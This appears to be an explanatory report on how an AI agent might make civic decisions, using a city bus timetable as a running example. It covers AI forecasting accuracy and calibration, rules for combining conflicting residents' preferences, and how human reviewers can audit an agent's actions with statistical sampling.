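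On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, Hindustan Times reports. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Entrants had to predict, among other things, the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centre construction. The winning bot's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

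The cup is open to anyone, so the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, describes tournament results like these as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasting systems, compares them with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024. The institute estimates how they would have done on newer questions, and it acknowledges that the estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the comparison because of this two-year gap. Good Judgment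 has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the objection is sound, and the institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

A second objection, which matters more for an agent, is that forecasters can copy a market price on some of the test's questions. These questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the current price with each one. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared forecasters with that price. By 11 August 2026, the test had covered 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough results had done worse than the price they received. None had clearly beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. A system could therefore look good on these questions by staying close to the price, but an agent predicting the effects of a city's evening timetable would have no market price to follow.

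These successes still make it plausible that an AI system could forecast fuel prices or the chance of a strike well enough to help the bus agent. They are weaker evidence that it could forecast the effects of the agent's own actions, since few of these questions are about what a particular decision would change.

### New plans, long delays, rare harms and other agents

AI forecasters do well in large part because they read widely and find out how often similar things have happened before. A new kind of action has no such history. Forecasters may have had this problem with progress in AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year, and cites a forecast that gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026. An agent that invents an unusual timetable would need forecasts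 about a new kind of action, where past cases help least.

Long delays also reduce accuracy. In the Freeciv test, nine models had an average Brier score of 0.205 at 30 turns ahead and 0.264 at 210 turns, which is slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would score by answering 50% to every question. The models could read the reports almost perfectly, so their errors came from forecasting. None of them was among the strongest available by autumn 2026, and forecasting a game differs from forecasting a real city. But evidence on real forecasts over many years is scarce, because competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

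Rare harms may be the most serious gap in prediction. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models 60 data points from a simulated epidemic in which infections were growing ever faster. The models had to predict a range of values up to 210 steps ahead, but a public-health measure then brought infections down. More capable models made worse forecasts (the rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62) because they detected the accelerating growth and extended it too far. When growth was linear before the fall, more capable models made better forecasts (0.61).

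On real measles data from 1,339 seasons in American states, more capable models again made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead. Knowledge of the subject didn't reliably correct the long-range forecasts. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices during Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, its response mentioned that a currency reform could stabilize them. But its forecasts still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

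Ordinary tests can miss large forecasting errors. On yes-or-no questions about the Freeciv games, more capable models did better, even though their long-range predictions of amounts were worse. A model can correctly answer "Will the treasury be larger than it is now?" even if its estimate of the amount is wrong by a factor of a thousand. The city should therefore test an agent's forecasts of costs or passenger numbers as ranges before trusting them. If van bookings double every month from 40 to 80 to 160, the agent needs to consider that the city will soon run out of night workers.

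Few of these tests include many agents that act at once. Lee and colleagues note that the opponents in their game follow fixed rules, so forecasting skill there may not carry over to opponents who adapt. Suppose five delivery companies each use an agent to find a quiet street, and every agent correctly predicts that 20 more vans would cause no delays there. If all five choose the same street, it gets 100 more vans, and the predictions fail because each assumed that nobody else would change their plans. The bus agent could ask other large operators to share their plans, or run its simulation several times with different guesses about what they will do.

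### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as its stated probabilities imply. Suppose a model assigns a 90% chance to the vans being reliable on each of 100 evenings, and they are reliable on 70. The model is overconfident, and the city should treat its 90% as about 70%. In the earlier comparison with plan A, the vans were the better choice only if they had more than a 75% chance of being reliable, so this correction would reverse the decision.

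Noticing this takes a fair number of forecasts. If the vans are reliable on only 7 of 10 evenings, the result may be bad luck, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 7% of the time. If they are reliable on only 70 of 100, luck is not a plausible explanation.

A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. A forecaster who says "70%" every evening would be perfectly calibrated in this example but couldn't tell the city which evenings to worry about. Another forecaster could say 90% on three-quarters of the evenings and 10% on the rest, and also be perfectly calibrated. The second forecaster would have the better Brier score, 0.09 compared with 0.21.

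Models can be calibrated for the near future but badly wrong further ahead. In the Freeciv games, Lee and colleagues asked models for a treasury value that the real one should fall below only 10% of the time. At the longest delays, the real value fell below it about half the time. An agent that used that figure as its worst case would be planning for a nearly typical result.

### Giving scores an error range

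An action score should come with a range. The agent can draw up many scenarios, score the plan in each, and report the range that contains, say, the middle 80% of the scores. It should also check its past ranges against what happened. If its 80% ranges contained the actual result only 55% of the time, they were too narrow, and the agent should widen new ranges by the amount that would have made the past ones contain the result 80% of the time.

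Comparing the score ranges of two plans can be misleading, because the same weather affects both. Suppose one plan scores 0.44 on a clear night and 0.24 in snow, while another scores 0.34 and 0.14. The first plan is better by 0.10 in either case, but the overlap between the ranges makes the choice look uncertain. The agent should score both plans in the same scenarios and give a range for the difference between their scores.

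The range should also include uncertainty about the votes and the fit scores, though combining these with uncertainty about the predicted impact takes care. If a plan leads by 0.10 and the range for its lead runs from −0.15 to 0.35, the agent has only weak grounds for preferring it. Reporting the lead without the range would make a near guess look like the residents' decision.

### When no prediction is trustworthy

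Software can easily detect some signs that a prediction may be unreliable. The agent may have no record of similar actions, several independent forecasts may disagree, or a small change in an assumption may reverse the ranking of the plans. Agreement between forecasts is less informative than disagreement, because models often make the same mistakes.

The agent should then look for an action it can undo. Suppose the vans have a 60% chance of improving the score by 0.4 each week and a 40% chance of lowering it by 0.5. If the city commits to them for a year, the expected gain is 0.04 a week. If it tries them for one week and continues only if they work, the expected gain is about 0.24 a week. This assumes that one week is enough to show whether the vans work and that stopping them does no harm. But a trial in December might reveal little about July, and some nurses may already have sold their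 cars.

If an action is irreversible and waiting is safe, the agent should wait and collect more information. It could ask drivers and night workers about the plan, since they may know something that no forecast includes. If the decision can't wait, a sensible rule is to discard any plan that could plausibly cause severe harm and choose among the rest, even if a discarded plan has the highest average score. How severe and how plausible a harm must be to rule out a plan is a value judgement, so residents should settle it in advance.

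Keeping the present timetable is often the cautious choice, but it can still cause harm. If the last bus leaves at 23:10 and the late shift ends at 23:15, keeping the timetable strands the same nurses every night. The agent should predict and score that outcome too, instead of giving the present timetable a zero because nothing changes.

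## How should conflicting preferences be combined?

Even if an agent could predict every impact perfectly, it would still have to choose between plans that help some residents and harm others. The scoring formula from Konya and colleagues makes this choice implicitly, in two steps. One function, ψ, turns everyone's votes on an item into a single weight, and another, γ, turns the weights and fits into a single score. They offer averaging the votes and adding up the items only as an example.

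### One town with two groups

Suppose 80% of the bus city's residents travel by day and 20% work at night. The weights in the original bus example were averages over these two groups:

| | Day users (80%) | Night workers (20%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of short waits | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weight of lower cost | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Weight of night workers getting home | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
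| Score of A: cut night routes, add day buses | 0.52 | −0.38 | 0.34 |
| Score of B: change nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of C: on-demand vans | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The fits here measure changes from the present timetable, so B scores 0. If residents judge plans by their group's scores, five common rules lead to these choices:

| Rule | How the agent chooses | With vans | Without vans |
|---|---|---|---|
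| Average | Highest average score | C | A |
| Majority | The plan that most people prefer to each alternative | A | A |
| Worst-off group | Highest score in whichever group likes the plan least | C | B |
| Cross-group agreement | Highest average among plans that every group scores above zero, or no change if there are none | C | B |
| Exclusion, then average | Highest average after discarding plans that more than 15% of people score below zero | C | B |

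The vans help both groups, so four of the rules favour them. Majority rule favours A because day users outnumber night workers and prefer A by 0.10, even though night workers prefer the vans by 0.90.

If the vans are unavailable, averaging favours A and the worst-off rule favours B. A good argument for averaging is that someone with an equal chance of being any resident would expect the highest score from it. But residents know who they are, and an agent that makes hundreds of decisions this way could disappoint the same 20% every time. The worst-off rule prevents this, but it would also reject a plan that scores 0.9 for 99% of residents and −0.01 for the rest. Because the scores measure changes, the rule protects whoever would lose most, which may not be the group that has the least now.

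A city could also mix averaging with the worst-off rule. If the worst-off group's score has weight λ and the average has weight 1 − λ, A scores 0.34(1 − λ) − 0.38λ, which is positive when λ is below 0.47.

Cross-group agreement rewards plans that appeal to groups with different views. Unlike the worst-off rule, it can favour a plan that scores 0.9 in one group and 0.1 in the other over one that scores 0.2 in both. Community Notes, which adds users' corrections to posts on X, uses a more elaborate version of cross-group agreement.

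Rules about groups depend on which groups the city compares. If it compared districts, and night workers made up a fifth of each one, every district would score A at 0.34 and the worst-off rule would favour A. The average also depends on whose preferences the city counts. Konya and colleagues think a system that affects only some people should follow their wishes. If the city counted only people who travel after 11 p.m., and 70% of them were night workers, A's average would fall to −0.11. But A also adds day buses, so it would be hard to justify leaving out day users.

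Small groups also need extra votes, since only about 12 of 60 randomly chosen voters will be night workers. The city could collect 60 votes from each group and still weight the groups by size when it calculates the average. Comparing many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If 20 groups each have an independent 5% chance of looking badly off through sampling error alone, the chance that at least one will is 64%.

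### Combining items first or people first

A majority can support everything an action would bring about and still oppose the action. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, give an example with five voters and three items:

| Voter | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Total for an action that fulfils all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
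| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Majority | 3 to 2 for | 3 to 2 for | 3 to 2 for | 3 to 2 against |

A city that decided each item separately would carry out the action. But voters 1, 2 and 3 each oppose two of the three items the action would bring about, so the action would lose a direct vote. This is known as Anscombe's paradox. It arises because the opponents object to different items, so no item has a majority against it.

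The weighted sum gives the action a score of 0.6 whether the software averages the votes on each item first or adds up each voter's items first. This makes the weighted sum more consistent than majority voting, but readers can't tell from the score that three of the five voters oppose the action.

Under the worst-off rule, the decision depends on whether the agent combines the groups' weights before scoring or combines their scores afterward. In the bus city without vans, the agent could take the lower of the two groups' weights for each item, which gives 0.4, −0.2 and 0.4. A then scores 0.02 and narrowly beats B. If the agent instead scores A for each group and takes the lower score, A gets −0.38 and loses. The item-by-item weights describe neither group, because they combine the night workers' weak interest in short waits with the day users' weak interest in getting night workers home.

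Konya and colleagues' formula combines the votes on each item before it combines the items, so it never calculates a score for each group. A city that wants to protect a group from the overall effect of a plan should score the plan for each group separately and combine the groups last. This takes more data, because the city needs each group's votes on every item. Inferring those votes is risky, given how far preference inference misjudged groups' approval in Lequeu and colleagues' tests.

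Anscombe's paradox requires more than half the voters to disagree with the majority on more than half the items, so more than a quarter of all votes must be on the losing side. The paradox is therefore impossible if the winning side gets at least 75% of the votes on average. This rule goes back to Wagner, and Baharav and colleagues extend it to voters who give the items different importance. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a result that the paradox also can't occur if every two voters differ on less than about 41% of the items. A city with serious disagreements may meet neither condition.

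The agent can check for some of these conflicts directly. Baharav and colleagues prove that it is computationally hard to tell whether some other package of decisions would beat the item-by-item majority, but an agent with a list of 100 plans has only 4,950 pairs to compare.

A vote on whole plans isn't necessarily the better guide. In the five-voter example, an action that contradicted all three items would win three to two, even though a majority opposes each part of it. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) describes a similar result that can occur in elections, the Ostrogorski paradox, in which most voters support a party that disagrees with most voters on most issues.

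### Paraphrased items and near-identical plans

The result can also change when residents phrase the same wish in more than one way. Suppose someone adds "Nobody should wait long for a bus" to the list, and it gets the same votes and fits as the item about short waits. A's score rises by 0.72, to 1.06, and C's rises by 0.08, to 0.52, so the agent now cuts the night routes. Dividing by the number of items doesn't help, since it divides both scores by four.

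This can happen without cheating. Waiting is a common complaint, so many people will write about it in their own words, while fewer will write about getting home from a late shift. But an organised group could also cause it by submitting 20 versions of the same wish.

One remedy is clustering, in which software groups items with similar meanings and counts each group once. Konya and colleagues suggest it for summarizing participants' statements, and it would help here too. If the software averages the contributions of the two items about waiting, A returns to 0.34 and C to 0.44.

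An item and its opposite are also duplicates, so the scoring method should average each item's weight times its fit instead of averaging the votes. If residents give "Long waits are fine" a weight of −0.8 and A contradicts it with a fit of −0.9, the item adds another 0.72 to A's score.

Clustering can merge items that should stay separate. "Short waits at the hospital after 11 p.m." is close in meaning to "short waits", but A fulfils the general item and contradicts the one about the hospital. If the software merged them, everyone else's concern would partly hide the night workers'. It is safer to merge items only if each group also votes on them similarly and they fit each of many plans about equally well.

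Removing duplicates may also remove information about importance, since people tend to write about what matters to them. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) ranked AI systems by treating each test task as a voter. They decided against methods that ignore copies of a task, because those methods leave no way to give important tasks more weight. A city could instead give each resident 100 points to divide among the clusters, which would measure importance without rewarding repetition.

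If the agent combines rankings instead of scores, adding near-identical plans can change which plan wins. Under the Borda count, a plan gets one point from each voter for every plan that the voter ranks below it. With 100 residents in the split town, A gets 160 points, C 120 and B 20. If the agent lists three more timetables that differ from B by a minute, A gets 400 points and C gets 420, so C wins although nobody has changed their opinion of either plan. An agent that generates thousands of similar timetables would often have this problem. The weighted sum avoids it by scoring each plan on its own.

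### How strongly people feel

Votes of 1, 0 and −1 give everyone an equal say, but they don't record how strongly people feel. A nurse who can't get home without night buses counts the same as someone who mildly approves of them. People's choices between pairs of outputs, which developers use to train models, also leave out this information. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much worse off people can be as a result.

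They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually achieves. Utility is how much a person values an option, from 0 to 1. A distortion of 2 means that people get half the value they could have had. The theory assumes that a person chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the person's utility and β measures how reliably people choose the option they value more.

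Suppose β is 5, and 60% of people value X at 0.4 and Y at 0. The other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. Y has the higher average utility, 0.40 compared with 0.24. But people in the larger group choose X 88% of the time, so X wins 53% of all comparisons. A method that picks X has a distortion of 0.40 / 0.24, or about 1.67.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). For β = 5, this limit is about 2.5, and adding more people doesn't lower it. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. For large β, the worst-case distortion of ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is at least about twice as high. The ordinary method's distortion can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

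These are worst cases for pairwise comparisons, so the numbers don't apply directly to votes on items, but those votes lack the same information. Gölz and colleagues also mention a simpler model where each person votes for an option with a probability equal to how much they value it. The number of votes is then an unbiased estimate of the option's total value. Averaging the votes on items would be easier to defend if residents behaved this way, but someone who mildly approves of night buses may vote for them as reliably as the nurse does.

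The city could ask people to rate how strongly they feel, but people use rating scales differently. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out that doubling one person's numbers can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person's favourite stays the same. They propose replacing each person's score for a policy with a percentile, the share of all possible policies that the person likes no better. Under their max-quantile rule, the agent chooses the policy whose lowest percentile across people is highest. They prove that some policy always reaches at least the 37th percentile (1/e) for everyone, and that no higher guarantee holds in every case.

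Alamdari and colleagues tested several rules in a simulation where an inspector can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. In one version, five people each cared about a different warehouse. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 when the inspector maximized total reward, 0.29 under the worst-off rule, and 0.02 under both the max-quantile rule and the Borda count. But the researchers gave people randomly different reward scales and then removed those differences when measuring inequality, which favours rules that ignore scale. They also assumed that everyone's rewards were known exactly.

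A city could try this by scoring each plan against 10,000 random workable timetables. If A beat 95% of them for day users but only 10% for night workers, and the vans beat 80% for both groups, the agent would choose the vans. But the percentiles depend on how the city generates the random timetables. Adding more timetables that are terrible for night workers would raise A's percentile for that group.

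### Lotteries and separate treatment

Majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose residents prefer plan A to plan B by a margin of 20 percentage points, B to plan C by 40, and C to A by 40. Whichever plan the agent chooses, a majority would prefer another. A maximal lottery picks a plan at random, with probabilities set so that no plan or other lottery would beat it on average. Here it picks A 40% of the time, B 40%, and C 20%. Against A, for example, the lottery loses by 20 points when it draws B and wins by 40 when it draws C, so it breaks even on average.

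Maximal lotteries also solve the problem of near-identical plans, because adding exact copies of a plan only splits its probability between the original and the copies. Lanctot and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for comparing AI systems partly for this reason.

But if one plan beats every other, a maximal lottery always chooses it. In the split town that plan is A, so night workers get no protection. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they applied a maximal lottery to votes from LMArena, a website where people compare language models' answers. The lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, although that model did much worse with users of some languages. Khalaf and colleagues propose a robust lottery, which maximizes the lowest win rate in any group. It divided the probability among four models.

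With vans available, a robust lottery in the split town would choose A half the time and C half the time. This may be reasonable for deciding which model answers a question, but it would cut the night routes on half of all evenings. Running the vans every evening would be much better for night workers and only slightly worse for day users. The lottery doesn't account for this because it uses only people's rankings of the plans.

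Some conflicts disappear if different people can have different things. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give the example of two equally large groups, each of which values its favourite response at 1 and the other group's favourite at 0. Giving everyone the same response yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each group its favourite yields 1. The paper's training method achieves Gölz and colleagues' limit on distortion for every group the developers name in advance, even if the groups overlap, provided the system has information on which groups each person belongs to.

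Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The bus agent could use this approach for travel advice, which it can adapt to each passenger, but not to set the last bus's departure time, which has to be the same for everyone.

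### Discarding plans that too many people reject

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that decide which options are acceptable before anyone picks a winner. Each voter rates the options and marks which ones they accept. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as acceptance by at least half the voters. A threshold can't distinguish scattered objections from a strong objection that a whole group shares. In the split town, A passes any threshold up to 80%.

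Dong and colleagues therefore propose a veto for groups. A group can block an option if none of its members accept it and they all prefer enough of the other options to it. For a group with 20% of the voters, "enough" means more than 80% of the options on the list. Night workers prefer two of the three plans to A, or 67%, so they can't block it. If the list had six plans and they liked A least, they would prefer five of the six to A, or 83%, and could block it.

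This proportional veto sometimes lets through options that hardly anyone accepts. In surveys from nine elections, the least accepted option that passed was typically acceptable to only 4% of voters. Dong and colleagues' preferred version compares the size of the objecting group with the number of people who accept the option. When 20 people object and 80 accept, the objectors can block roughly the worst quarter of the list instead of the worst fifth. An option that more than half the voters reject always fails.

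The simpler rules often failed minorities in Dong and colleagues' tests. In 50 of 319 sets of chatbot responses from the CoVal data, a majority threshold let through an option that the proportional veto would have blocked. In 60 simulated decisions about who should receive a kidney, the majority threshold did this 37 times and a rule based on average utility did it 27 times. The preferred version had no such failures because its definition rules them out. The tests show that the problem occurs in realistic data, but they don't show whether people would prefer the new rule.

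When each group can veto a share of the listed plans, whoever writes the list has a lot of power. Suppose the agent lists 12 plans, 10 of which cut the night routes in slightly different ways. Night workers could veto two of those 10, but the other eight would remain. The agent should merge near-identical plans before it applies the veto, and include the current timetable as an option.

Residents also haven't marked which plans they accept. Software could assume that people reject any plan with a negative personal score, but residents who knew this could exaggerate their objections to gain a veto. Dong and colleagues assume that voters are truthful. Their rules can also leave several plans on the list, or none, so the city would still need a way to pick a winner and a fallback.

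### Who should choose the rule?

Without vans, the choice between averaging and the worst-off rule determines whether the city cuts its night routes. Anyone who can choose the rule after seeing the scores can therefore choose the plan. The city should set the rule before the agent scores anything, and the company that runs the agent shouldn't choose it alone.

The flaw in choosing the rule by simple majority vote is that day users could vote for majority rule. It might be better for a deliberative panel to compare the rules on invented towns, without members knowing which rule would favour their own group, and for the elected council to adopt the result. The panel could recommend different rules for different decisions. Averaging seems reasonable for small, reversible changes whose burdens fall on different people each time, while the case for exclusion is stronger when a plan could strand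 someone at night.

Konya and colleagues suggest publishing the votes when the calculation is simple, so that anyone can repeat it. That would reveal an arithmetic mistake but not an unfair rule. The city should also publish each group's score, because A's overall score of 0.34 doesn't show that night workers scored it at −0.38. If the agent already has each group's weights, it can apply several rules to the same fit scores with almost no extra work. When the rules select different plans, the disagreement is about fairness, which better forecasts won't settle, and people should decide.

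## Which actions should the few human reviewers look at?

When the fairness rules disagree about a plan, or nobody trusts the forecast, the bus agent can refer the plan to human reviewers. They need hours to study a plan properly, so they can judge only a limited number in a given period. That number is the city's review budget.

### What careful judgement costs and buys

Members of a citizens' assembly learn about a subject and question experts and affected groups before they discuss it and vote on recommendations. Konya and colleagues say an assembly usually takes five to thirty days. If the 100 members of Ireland's assembly on abortion worked seven hours a day for five weekends, they spent about 7,000 hours on one subject, which is enough time for 2.5 million ten-second votes.

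In return, a city hopes to learn what the public would think if everyone had studied the question. Ireland offers only limited support for this hope, even though the assembly's 64% was close to the referendum's 66.4%. The assembly voted on unrestricted abortion up to twelve weeks, and the referendum only on repealing the ban. A voter could want to remove the ban and still oppose abortion on request at eleven weeks, so the referendum doesn't show how many voters shared the assembly's view. The closeness also owes something to luck, because even a perfectly random sample of 100 voters has a margin of error of about nine points, so nobody could count on a gap of 2.4. Ireland is also a single case, which people might not cite so often if the figures had differed.

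Deliberative Polling, which Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, measures the effect of discussion more directly. Organisers poll a random sample, invite the respondents to a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts, then poll them again. Sometimes they also poll people who didn't attend, to separate the effect of the weekend from that of the news. The bus city could try this with a few plans. If discussion hardly affects how people rate small timetable changes, short individual reviews are good enough for those, and the city can save the panel for plans where discussion shifts ratings a lot.

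Condorcet's work on juries in the late 1700s implies that adding reviewers helps only if each one is right more often than wrong. If 11 reviewers judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 92% of the time. If a misleading briefing lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 40%, the majority is right only 25% of the time. The city may therefore gain more from a better briefing than from a larger panel.

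### Three uses of a review budget

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a month and reviewers can judge 300 of them. The city can spend those reviews in three ways:

| Use | Which actions people see | What the city gains |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | Any action, with equal probability | An estimate of how often the scoring model is wrong |
| Targeted review | Uncertain, high-stakes or contested actions | A chance to stop particular mistakes |
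| Review of new kinds of action | Actions with impacts unlike any that people have judged | Preferences that the existing items don't cover |

Targeted review catches far more mistakes than random review. Suppose software marks 1,000 of the month's 10,000 actions as uncertain, and the scoring model is wrong about 30% of those and 2% of the other 9,000. That makes 480 mistakes, or 4.8% of all actions. Reviewing 200 marked actions would find about 60 of them, while reviewing 200 random actions would find about 10.

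But a city that reviewed only marked actions would conclude that the model is wrong 30% of the time, six times the actual rate. It would also miss the 180 mistakes among the unmarked actions, where the model was confident.

The city can correct the estimate by reviewing some actions from both groups and weighting the results by the size of each group. If people review 100 random actions from each group and find 30 mistakes among the marked actions and 2 among the unmarked ones, the estimated error rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2% = 4.8%. This works only if every action has a known, nonzero chance of review. The estimate is still imprecise, because the 2 mistakes could easily have been 0 or 5, which would give estimates of 3% or 7.5%. For the most precise estimate, the city should use nearly three-quarters of its reviews on unmarked actions, even though those reviews find fewer mistakes.

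Random review is also a poor way to find rare harms. If 200 random reviews turn up no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 150 actions a month.

#### Choosing the targets

Reviewers should look first at the actions with the highest expected loss, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would cause, rather than rank actions by uncertainty alone. Suppose a ten-minute delay affects five passengers and has a 40% chance of being a mistake. Its expected loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20 passenger-minutes. Cancelling a last bus may have only a 3% chance of being a mistake, but if it leaves 40 people waiting 90 minutes for another way home, its expected loss is 0.03 × 3,600 = 108 passenger-minutes. Reviewers should therefore look at the cancellation before the delay, even though the model's prediction about it is much less uncertain.

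In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) suggest asking whether better measurement would resolve the conflict over a contested action. If the ranking of two bus plans changes with the forecast of van reliability, a week's trial would help more than a panel. If the ranking depends on which rule is used, because one protects night workers and another doesn't, more data won't settle the matter. Hughes and Nguyen would apply stricter checks as the stakes rise, and have the system offer a few options or refer the case when tiny changes in the weights change the winner. Their small benchmark tests whether a system follows their procedure, and they leave comparison with independent human judgement to future work.

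#### New kinds of action

Suppose the agent proposes that night buses wait outside the hospital with their engines running so that nurses can board early. A reviewer who lives on that street objects to the noise, which none of the 200 items mentions. The city can turn the objection into an item and ask residents to vote on it. The software will then count noise against every later plan, so a single review like this can change thousands of scores.

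The software could find such gaps by looking for predicted impacts that are far in meaning from any impact people have judged, using the same embeddings that retrieve relevant items. The scoring model's confidence won't reveal these gaps, because an impact that no item covers adds nothing to the score.

### Correcting an average with a random sample

Reviewing randomly chosen actions can also correct the model's average rating. Suppose a model gives 10,000 actions an approval rating between 0 and 1, and the ratings average 0.70. A panel then rates 200 of those actions, chosen at random, and its ratings average 0.08 lower than the model's for the same actions. Subtracting this difference gives a corrected average of 0.62.

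Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to calculate a valid margin of error for such an estimate without any assumptions about how the model works. If f is the model's rating, Y the panel's, N the number of actions the model rated and n the number the panel rated, the corrected average is

(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

where the first sum covers all the model's ratings and the second covers only the actions that the panel saw. The 95% margin of error is

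1.96 × √(σ²_d / n + σ²_f / N)

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the differences between the two ratings and σ_f that of the model's ratings. With σ_d = 0.30 and σ_f = 0.25, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/200 + 0.0625/10,000), or about 0.042. The average that the panel would have given to all 10,000 actions is therefore probably between 0.58 and 0.66.

If the city used only the panel's 200 ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.40, the margin would be 1.96 × 0.40/√200, or about 0.055. The panel would have to rate about 350 actions to reach a margin of 0.042 without the model, so the model's ratings saved about 150 reviews. If the city had used only the model's ratings, it would have reported an incorrect estimate of 0.70 with a margin of only 0.005.

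The saving depends on how well the model's ratings follow the panel's. Suppose both sets of ratings have a standard deviation of 0.40 and the correlation between them is only 0.3. The margin is then 0.066, wider than with the panel alone. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by choosing how much weight to give the model, from none to full. Here the weight would be about 0.3 and the margin 0.053. Its experiments and theory indicate that the adjusted method is essentially never worse than using the panel alone or giving the model full weight.

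*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human ratings a study needs, given the model's accuracy. In the bus example, halving the margin of 0.042 would take about 830 reviews, so the city should decide what precision it needs before recruiting a panel.

#### What makes the correction valid

The 200 actions have to represent the other 9,800. If the panel rated only the actions that software marked as uncertain, the difference of 0.08 would describe those actions and could be far too large or too small for the rest. A sample from April may also misrepresent December, when the agent has to deal with snow.

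The model must also not be trained on the same panel ratings used to check it, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If developers train the model on the 200 ratings and then compare it with those ratings, it will look more accurate than it is. The city could set some ratings aside for training, but with only 200 that would be wasteful. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) propose splitting the ratings into several parts and using each part to check a model trained on the others, so every rating helps with both training and checking. They found this consistently more precise than setting aside a fixed share for training.

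#### Why it certifies no single action

Even after the correction, the panel's rating of any particular action is very uncertain. The differences between the model's and the panel's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, so an action that the model rates at 0.70 could plausibly get anything from about 0.03 to 1 from the panel. Subtracting 0.08 from every rating also leaves the order of the actions unchanged, so it can't make the agent choose a better one.

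An average difference can hide much larger differences within groups of actions. Suppose the model rates day routes correctly but rates night routes, which make up 20% of actions, 0.40 too high. The average difference is 0.08. If the city subtracts 0.08 from every rating, night routes will still be 0.32 too high and day routes will be 0.08 too low. About 40 of 200 random reviews would cover night routes, enough to estimate the night-route difference to within about 0.09. The city should therefore report that difference separately.

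The average for all actions can also make the actions the agent chooses look better than they are, because high scores are more likely to be overestimates. The city should therefore draw one random sample from the actions the agent took and a smaller one from the plans it rejected. Without reviewing rejected plans, people cannot notice a good plan that the model scored too low.

### Letting a model decide when it is sure

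Another way to save human attention is to let a model decide the cases it is confident about and refer the rest to people. This requires the model's confidence to be well calibrated. In *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024), language models compared pairs of texts, and even GPT-4 overestimated how often people would agree with it.

Jung and colleagues propose a way to set the confidence threshold that comes with a guarantee. For example, a city could require that the model agree with the majority of people on at least 90% of the cases it decides. The procedure has four steps:

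1. People judge a calibration set, which had 500 cases in the main experiments.
2. Software starts with a very strict threshold and counts how often the model disagreed with people on the cases above it.
3. From this count, it calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be.
4. It lowers the threshold step by step and stops before this upper limit exceeds 10%.

The third step guards against choosing a threshold that looks good enough only by luck. Suppose 200 calibration cases lie above a threshold and the model got 18 of them wrong, or 9%. A model with a true error rate of 10% would do at least this well 37% of the time, so the procedure allows at most 14 errors if the guarantee has to hold for 90% of calibration sets.

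To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues have the model imitate several annotators. Each prompt contains a few examples of one annotator's choices, and they average the answers across up to five simulated annotators. Confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. With GPT-4, this method cut calibration error by about half. Imitating people is less risky here than with an AI representative, because the simulated answers help decide whether people should look at a case and aren't presented as anyone's views.

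To save money, a cheap model judges first and passes uncertain cases to a stronger one. If the strongest model is also unsure, the system gives no verdict. Jung and colleagues repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Texts | Target for agreement | Splits where GPT-4 alone met the target | Splits where the cascade met it | Cases the cascade decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 0% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
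| Chatbot replies | 85% | 0% | 91.0% | 63.2% |
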